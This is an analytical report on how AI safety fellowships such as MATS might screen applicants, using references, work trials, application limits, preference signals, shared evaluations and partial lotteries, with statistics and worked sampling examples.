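Employers and funders interviewed by MATS said the strongest evidence about a candidate was having worked with them directly, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They considered this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. This makes sense because a supervisor sees how someone chooses what to try next and what they do when an experiment fails, while a paper shows only what worked. Similarly, Hall and colleagues found that referees' ratings of PhD students predicted publications, while grades and test scores didn't.

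A reference is much more useful if the reader knows how generous the referee is. Suppose true differences between applicants have a variance of 1, ordinary errors in judgment have a variance of 1, and differences in generosity between referees have a variance of 2. The reference then has a reliability of 0.25. If the reader can correct for each referee's generosity, the reliability doubles to 0.5, and the validity rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

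Interviewees trusted calibrated references from known AI safety researchers but got little from ordinary academic ones, because professors routinely describe their students as brilliant. Some wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help if mentors scored fellows in the same way, but a MATS mentor usually has only one or two fellows at a time, so it could take years to learn whether one mentor's 8 is another's 7. Asking how a fellow compares with everyone the mentor has supervised would probably reveal more than a score out of ten. Mentors may also score more generously once they know a low score could keep a fellow from getting a job.

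### Who has the right referee

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares summer 2026 applicants by the type of referee they listed. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one, the largest gap for any referee type. For referees who were academics in AI or machine learning, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%.

The first gap is slightly misleading. The people without a safety referee include 412 who had no categorized referee, often because MATS had turned them away before they finished applying. Streams ranked 8.9% of applicants who had only another kind of referee. The gap is still large, but reviewers could see the references when they chose, so it partly reflects how much they valued those references.

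The gap is weak evidence about research performance. In a sample of 59 fellows from the previous cohort, MATS found that knowing whether someone had a safety referee did not help predict mentors' ratings once the central reviewers' scores were known. That sample is small and, more importantly, both analyses record only where the referee worked, not what the referee wrote, so they can't test the calibrated references that employers value.

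Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants, or 11%, had a referee from an AI safety organization. If MATS had read only those 250 applications, it would have missed 140 of the 189 people whom streams ranked. MATS's analysis recommends showing reviewers more prominently whether an applicant has such a referee, because this is the easiest way to tell whether the person is already in the field. Used this way, the referee's employer is another credential, and it favors people who live near a safety organization or have already got into a program.

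Applicants outside the field can still have good referees. For his applications, yeedrag listed two people who had watched him work: his manager from an internship at an insurance company, where he had tested AI systems for weaknesses, and a professor who had supervised his research on another subject. A program can make better use of such referees by asking every referee the same specific questions, such as which ideas in a project came from the applicant, instead of requesting a general letter. SPAR didn't require references in the round he applied to, so it is a possible place to earn one.

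Requesting references only after a first screen saves referees time, but it means that a reference can't help an applicant whom that screen has rejected. If two referees for each of 2,200 applicants spent 15 minutes each writing, they would spend 1,100 hours in total. References for only the best 200 would take 100 hours. For winter 2027, MATS collects referees' names at the start but contacts them only for selected applicants in the second stage.

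### Four-week work trials

Some of MATS's interviewees proposed four-week work trials, which would let employers see four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship does but would produce less research. Only three such trials fit into a 12-week program, so seeing that many candidates would also require larger groups or lighter supervision.

Interviewees also complained that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A four-week trial won't solve that, but it is better suited to testing whether someone can work effectively in a particular team, which an employer may need to know first.

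A trial takes far too much mentor time to use as a first screen. With an hour of supervision per person each week, four-week trials for 600 people would take 2,400 mentor hours, and mentors are what programs lack most. Trials for 32 people, as in Nanda's stream, would take 128 hours. If each person received MATS's stipend of $1,600 a week, the program would also pay about $205,000, or $25,600 for each of eight final places. Some of that money would pay for training the 24 people who weren't selected, so it isn't all a selection cost.

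Few people with jobs can take four weeks off for a one-in-four chance of a fellowship. Nanda's online phase is easier to fit in because only the last two weeks are full-time. In Ha's timetable, successful candidates also hear in mid-March and start on June 1, so most employees have time to give notice after they know the result.

### Limits on the number of applications

A program can reduce its reading by limiting how many mentors or projects each person applies to. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* makes it possible to estimate the effect. Multiplying the number of people in each group by their average number of streams gives about 8,900 applications in summer 2026:

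| Streams applied to | Applicants | Applications sent | People ranked by a stream | People ranked per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 310 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 3–5 | 246 | 960 | 46 | 4.8 |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2,280 | 51 | 2.2 |
| 11–15 | 142 | 1,750 | 38 | 2.2 |
| 16–20 | 78 | 1,410 | 23 | 1.6 |
| More than 20 | 82 | 2,170 | 19 | 0.9 |

The 82 people who applied to more than 20 streams sent almost a quarter of all applications. A limit of ten streams per person would have removed about 2,300 applications (26%) and saved mentors around 190 hours, at five minutes per application. A limit of five would have removed just over half of all applications.

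But 80 of the 189 people whom streams ranked had applied to more than ten streams. A limit of ten would have excluded those of the 80 who guessed wrong about which streams would rank them. It wouldn't have excluded all 80, because most would probably have kept the streams that suited them best.

MATS concludes that applying to more streams makes little difference after allowing for the strength of the application, and sees no strong case for a limit. Its model doesn't really support the first claim, because the number of streams has a standardized coefficient of 0.28, larger than the composite score's 0.19. Also, only 804 of the 1,059 people in the data reached review by streams, so some of those who listed one or two streams may have failed because no mentor saw their application.

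A limit on applications is hardest on newcomers, who know less about what each mentor wants. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, the writer says eight of the nine streams he applied to rejected him. He had no machine learning experience on his résumé and hadn't attended a top university. If he had been limited to five of those nine streams and picked them at random, he would have had a 56% chance of applying to the one that accepted him. He still advises people to write fewer, better applications, which is sensible if each extra one makes the others worse.

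### Marking a few favorites

Preference signals are a less strict limit. Applicants can apply to as many programs as they like but can mark only a few as favorites. Because applicants have so few signals, sending one is better evidence of interest than telling every program that it's their first choice.

Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each new PhD on the academic job market signal interest to two employers. Employers often have hundreds of applicants and can interview only a few. A signal is most useful to an employer that likes a candidate but doubts the candidate would come, such as a small college far from where the person studied. It is less useful to a famous department that assumes everyone is interested.

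US medical residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, has a similar problem with applicants who apply to dozens of programs. In its 2020–21 round, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) began letting each applicant send five signals of interest to programs, and other specialties followed. Applicants get interviews much more often from programs they signal, though partly because they signal programs that suit them. Orthopedic surgery later gave each applicant 30 signals, and its programs now interview few people who don't signal them, so the 30 signals work almost like a limit on applications.

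MATS already asks applicants to rank streams. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 61% of the 108 people who accepted offers in summer 2026 went to one of their top three choices, including 37% who went to their first. Another 22% went to their fourth choice or lower. A strict limit of three streams would have ruled out this last group's matches, but three signals would not have.

Signals are probably less useful for predicting who will accept an offer, at least at MATS, where 108 of 126 people accepted. They could be more useful for dividing applications between programs. Suppose 2,200 people apply to the same five programs and each applicant marks one favorite. Each program has 200 hours for full reviews. If the favorites are evenly spread, each program can review all 440 people who chose it in 147 hours, and every applicant gets one full review. With a shared credential screen,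 all five programs would read the same 600 applications.

Many people would choose the best-known program. If half of them chose MATS, it would need 367 hours. Applicants would also guess where they had the best chance, and people with friends in the field would guess better. Programs could reduce this advantage by publishing how many signals they received and what share of those applicants they admitted. A signal shows only interest, so reviewers shouldn't treat it as evidence of ability once they have opened the application.

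### Sharing evaluations between programs

Programs could also share the results of their reviews. A comment on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that organizations often recruit for very similar skills, and repeating the whole process is a lot of work for them and for applicants.

If the five programs in the example pooled their 1,000 review hours, they could fully review every application once and 800 of them twice. The second review would improve accuracy, because if two reviews each have a validity of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has a validity of 0.63.

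If programs rely on each other's decisions, one program's mistake can hurt an applicant's chances at all of them, as it can with a shared credential screen. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by an applicant whom MATS accepted after Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship had rejected him. MATS might not have accepted him if it had relied on either decision.

Sharing only favorable evaluations avoids most of this harm. A former MATS fellow has suggested that programs write references for promising applicants they reject. Each reference would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the program had no place for them, and recommend that other programs fast-track them. A strong applicant would then need only one program to recognize their ability. The fellow concedes that these references take much longer to write than an ordinary rejection, but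 they could save several other programs a first review.

If most programs wrote these letters, reviewers might start to count the lack of one against an applicant. Programs can limit that by reserving places in full review for people without letters, and by sharing scores from separate reviewers instead of a single verdict. Scores should also expire. MATS says it doesn't hold earlier applications against anyone and regularly accepts people who have applied several times, some of whom have presumably improved since their first rejection.

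## Admitting some applicants to review at random

Every filter described so far ranks applicants and gives the review places to those at the top. A program could instead assign some of those places at random. Near the cut-off, many applicants have scores too close to tell apart, so choosing among them at random may be as sensible as ranking them. A program could also read a random sample of rejected applications to find out which good applicants its screen misses.

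### Lotteries in research funding

Partial lotteries choose some candidates at random from a band or pool set by other criteria. Research funders have used them since 2013, mostly to decide who gets money rather than which applications get reviewed.

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to try a lottery. The council's Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000 for potentially transformative health research. Three panel members read each six-page application without the applicant's name and vote yes or no. Applications with at least two yes votes get a random number, and the council funds the lowest numbers until the money runs out. Between 2013 and 2019 the panels rejected far more applications than the lottery did. They turned down 308 of 394,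 and 56 of the other 86 won funding.

The British Academy leaves much more to chance. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked applications for grants of up to £10,000 against a quality threshold. About 60% pass, and the Academy picks the winners from those at random. In 2025–26, it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. At that pass rate, about one in three of those who passed would have won.

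The Academy's applicants and winners have both become more diverse. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), people of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% of applications and 11% of awards to 19% and 17%. The gap between the two shares didn't change, which suggests the draw mainly affected who applied. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) gives interim figures for all non-white researchers, who went from 25% of applications and 19% of winners to 35% and 34%. There the gap almost disappeared, so the draw may also have removed some bias in choosing winners.

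A lottery can also make the volume problem worse. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the Academy's partly randomised scheme with two of its fellowships and found that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. An increase like this helps a funder that wants new applicants, but it is a problem for a fellowship that already has too many.

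The Volkswagen Foundation tested whether experts choose better than chance. From 2017, staff in its Experiment! program for risky research ideas shortlisted 80 to 120 proposals per round, and a jury picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then drew the same number again at random from all the proposals the jury considered fundable, including the jury's picks. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), by DORA, an initiative to improve research assessment, adds that patents and effects on careers were also very similar.

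The jury's ranking may still have had some value. If four rounds used the lottery, each group had 60 to 80 projects, and the comparison would have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points in publication rates about half the time. Because the jury had already removed the proposals it thought unfundable, the result is evidence that ranking the remaining ones added little, but it doesn't support skipping the jury.

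Freiraum, a German program for innovative university teaching, is the closest to a fellowship's first screen because it draws lots before anyone reviews a proposal. In 2024, 5,792 eligible people sent a summary of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of them at random, invited full proposals and funded 152 after review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this process cost everyone involved a total of €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if all applicants had submitted full proposals from the start. Most of the saving came from applicants writing fewer full proposals.

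Luebber and colleagues weren't allowed to read the proposals, so they couldn't measure whether quality fell. In the two-stage model, a random shortlist does clearly worse than one based on even a weak credential. A fellowship that already has a score for every applicant would waste information by drawing its whole shortlist at random.

### A lottery near the cut-off

Random selection lowers the quality of the shortlist much less when it is used only for the close cases. Suppose the program with 2,200 applicants and 600 reviews gives 440 reviews to the people with the best credentials and draws the other 160 at random from the next 330. The average quality of the shortlist falls by less than 0.01 standard deviations compared with a strict cut-off, because a credential with a validity of 0.2 barely separates applicants whose credentials are so similar.

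The draw also helps when several programs use the same screen. If five programs share a credential score but hold separate draws, someone in the band who applies to all five has a 96% chance of being reviewed at least once. With a strict cut-off, all five programs would leave the same 170 applicants in that band unreviewed.

However, an applicant's chance of review still changes abruptly at the edges of the band. The applicant ranked 770th has a 48% chance of a review, while the one ranked 771st has none. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested existing lottery designs on reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It found that changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

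They suggest letting a candidate's chance of selection rise in a straight line with their score, from zero for weak candidates to one for strong ones. The program chooses how steep the line is, then moves it up or down until everyone's chances add up to the number of places. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A small change in a candidate's score then changes their chance only slightly.

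### Merit, morale and legitimacy

The main objection is that places should go to the best people. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves a version of this objection. If a funder knows exactly how scores relate to quality, some rule that doesn't use chance will do at least as well on average as any lottery. This holds even if the funder is uncertain about individual candidates, because it can still choose the people with the best prospects.

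They reply that real funders don't have such a model. Suppose a program has one place and knows only that two applicants' plausible ranges of quality overlap. If it picks one itself, then in the worst case it has no chance of getting the better applicant. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance, whichever applicant is better. This is a reason to draw lots if the program wants to guard against the worst case, but not if it only wants the best average result.

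Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, make a more practical case, arguing that review panels can't rank good proposals accurately and that bias affects the result. But an inaccurate ranking can still be better than none. Bedessem, in *Should we fund research randomly?*, criticizes the argument that peer review's failings justify giving out most public money for basic science at random. For fellowships, whether a draw makes sense probably depends on which step of selection it replaces. MATS reviewers' scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with mentors' later ratings, so more would be lost by replacing their judgment with a draw than by replacing a glance at a CV with one.

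Applicants' opinions of lotteries depend partly on their own results. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't. Among those who already knew their result, 78% of winners accepted it, compared with 44% of people the panels had declined. Only five people who had lost in the draw replied, and three of them accepted it. Freiraum's applicants were almost evenly split between a lottery before review and ordinary review. Most preferred the lottery when considering the work involved, but only 35% preferred it for fairness.

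Losing a draw may be easier to accept than being rejected on merit. Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that unsuccessful applicants could tell their universities they had passed the quality test. A fellowship could offer the same comfort by telling people they were in the band but lost the draw. The New Zealand council does something similar by separating "declined" from "fundable but not funded".

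A harder complaint is that rejected applicants deserve a reason, and a draw doesn't give them one. But if a program rejects someone over a tiny difference in a noisy score, its reason isn't much better. Publishing the rule should help, as should having someone independent supervise the draw, as the Volkswagen Foundation's legal adviser did. Applicants drawn for review also have little stigma to fear, because they must pass the same review as everyone else to get a place.

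A lottery may not save applicants time. Three-quarters of the New Zealand respondents said it made no difference to how long they spent on their application, since they still had to convince a panel first.

### Reading a random sample of rejected applicants

A draw near the cut-off doesn't tell a program anything about the people far below it. To learn about them, the program has to review some of them, and it can do so without changing its screen:

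1. Before anyone reads further, draw a random sample from everyone the screen rejected, and decide what result would lead to a change in the screen.
2. Mix the sample in with the shortlisted applications and remove the screening scores, so that reviewers don't know who came from where.
3. Give the sampled applicants the same questions, work tests and interviews as everyone else, and hold them to the same bar.
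4. Compare the share of each group that passes.
5. Let those who pass compete for places on equal terms, then follow the fellows' mentor evaluations and research, ideally without telling mentors who was in the sample.

Hiding which applicants failed the screen matters because a reviewer who knows may look for reasons to agree with it. Even then, reviewers who favor the same credentials as the screen will mark down the sampled applicants for the same reasons, and the audit will miss some of the screen's mistakes. Hiding education and employers until reviewers have scored the rest of the application reduces this problem.

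Suppose a program samples 60 of its 1,600 rejected applicants and three meet the bar for admission. That 5% rate implies about 80 admissible people among the 1,600. The estimate is very rough, since each person in the sample represents about 27 rejected applicants.

The exact 95% interval for the number of admissible applicants among the 1,600 runs from 18 to 220. It leaves out any total that would give a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. If only 17 were admissible, a sample of 60 would contain three or more of them 2.3% of the time. If 221 were admissible, it would contain three or fewer 2.4% of the time.

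This range is wide, but it excludes the two-stage model's figure of about 250, which would put nine or ten admissible people in the sample. A program that found only three would have learned that its screen agrees with its reviewers more than the model assumes. Even if the sample contained none, there could still be as many as 93 overall.

### How many applications to sample

The right sample size depends on what the program might do with the answer. At a pass rate of 5%, reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each application take 6 hours and 40 minutes to find one admissible person. At 10%, they take half as long. Suppose the program would loosen its screen if the rate were 10% and keep it if the rate were 5%:

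| Applications sampled | Reviewer hours | 95% interval for the 1,600 if 5% of the sample pass | Loosen the screen if at least | Wrongly loosens it when the true rate is 5% | Wrongly keeps it when the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 18 to 220 | 5 pass | 18% | 27% |
| 120 | 40 | 32 to 165 | 9 pass | 14% | 13% |
| 200 | 67 | 41 to 139 | 15 pass | 7% | 8% |

A random sample of 60 applicants is enough to detect a very bad screen, but making this decision with reasonable confidence takes about 200. Reviewing 200 would take a third of the program's 200-hour budget, or about $3,300 at $50 an hour. If the screen stays the same, the program can spread the reviews over three or four cohorts, at about 20 hours each.

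Admitting some applicants to review at random would lower the quality of the fellows only slightly. If the program in the two-stage model replaces the 60 lowest-ranked people on its shortlist with 60 chosen at random from the rejected group, the average quality of the fellows falls from 0.93 to about 0.91.

Following the fellows takes much longer. At three per cohort, a program would need more than 30 cohorts to reach the 100 or so fellows required to detect a moderate gap in performance. It should also expect a small gap, since in the model people with weak credentials who pass the same review perform slightly worse on average. If they do just as well as the others, the credential probably adds no information once someone has reviewed the application.

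### What happened when MATS made exceptions

MATS has some evidence of this kind from summer 2026, when it advanced some applicants whom its rubric grades alone would have stopped, though it chose them deliberately rather than at random. Streams ranked five of the 14 people MATS advanced for high coding scores and none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants. With so few people, the true share ranked could be as low as 16% for those with high coding scores and as high as 23% for the others.

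MATS added another 118 people below the cut-off because its language model had recommended them to particular streams. This excludes 15 recommended only to Neel Nanda. Streams ranked 13 of the 118, or 11%, compared with 19% of everyone from the empirical track who applied to streams. But they gave 45% of the 118 a work test, an interview or similar attention, close to the 50% for the track as a whole.

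MATS lists another 892 empirical applicants who were rejected at Stage 2 and got no special route. If streams had ranked 11% of them too, about 98 more people would have appeared on rankings. That is higher than the earlier estimate of about 80, and probably too high, because the model had selected the 118 as promising. The 118 averaged 2.25 on the composite, compared with 1.78 for the 892.

No stream gave the 892 a normal review. Reviewing 60 of them at random would have taken about 20 hours and given a fairer estimate than either group of exceptions did.

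MATS also describes the model's advice to reject people as highly accurate, because streams ranked the applicant in only six of the 803 cases where the model advised rejection. But all of these applicants had already reached the streams, and the streams knew what the model had advised. Half of the six cases came from one stream, which ranked three of the 11 people the model advised rejecting and about 14% of those the model recommended. These numbers are tiny, but they raise the possibility that a screen works well for most mentors and badly for a few. An audit should therefore record which streams its sampled applicants wanted.

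MATS's analysis recommends using the composite score as a hard floor, set at around the 30th to 40th percentile of people who reach the streams. This would save mentors some reading, but the program would no longer get evidence from letting low scorers through. A program with a hard floor therefore has more reason to review a random sample of the people below it.

### Comparing people around the cut-off

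A program that doesn't want to sample from the whole applicant pool can review people just below its cut-off. If the cut-off is at rank 600, for example, the applicants ranked 595th and 605th score almost the same on the screen. If those just below the cut-off pass review as often as those just above it, a strict cut-off there is hard to defend. The program can then lower it a little and check again.

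Economists use a similar comparison, called a regression discontinuity, to measure the effect of getting through. People just above and just below the cutoff have similar scores, so if those above it later do much better, the opportunity probably helped them. The effect of passing a first screen would be hard to detect, because only about one in five people who reach review get a place.

The comparison also requires the program to apply its cut-off strictly. MATS didn't do this in summer 2026. It let some low-scoring applicants through, many of them because of some other strength, so those applicants weren't typical of people with the same score.

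Even with a strict cut-off, the result applies only to people near it. In the two-stage model, about 18% of applicants around the cut-off would pass review, compared with 13% of those in the bottom tenth by credentials. Applying the 18% rate to everyone below the cut-off would overestimate the number of admissible people, giving about 290 instead of 250. The error could be much larger with a more accurate screen, and the estimate could be too low if the screen is bad at judging unusual applicants.

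A self-taught engineer with no degree, papers or prizes may be at the very bottom of a credential ranking, far below any cut-off. A random sample of all rejected applicants may include only a handful of such people, so a program that especially wants to know about them can sample them more heavily. For example, it could draw 30 people from the 400 with the weakest credentials and 30 from the other 1,200. To estimate how many of all 1,600 would pass review, it would then count each person who passes as about 13 applicants in the first group and 40 in the second.
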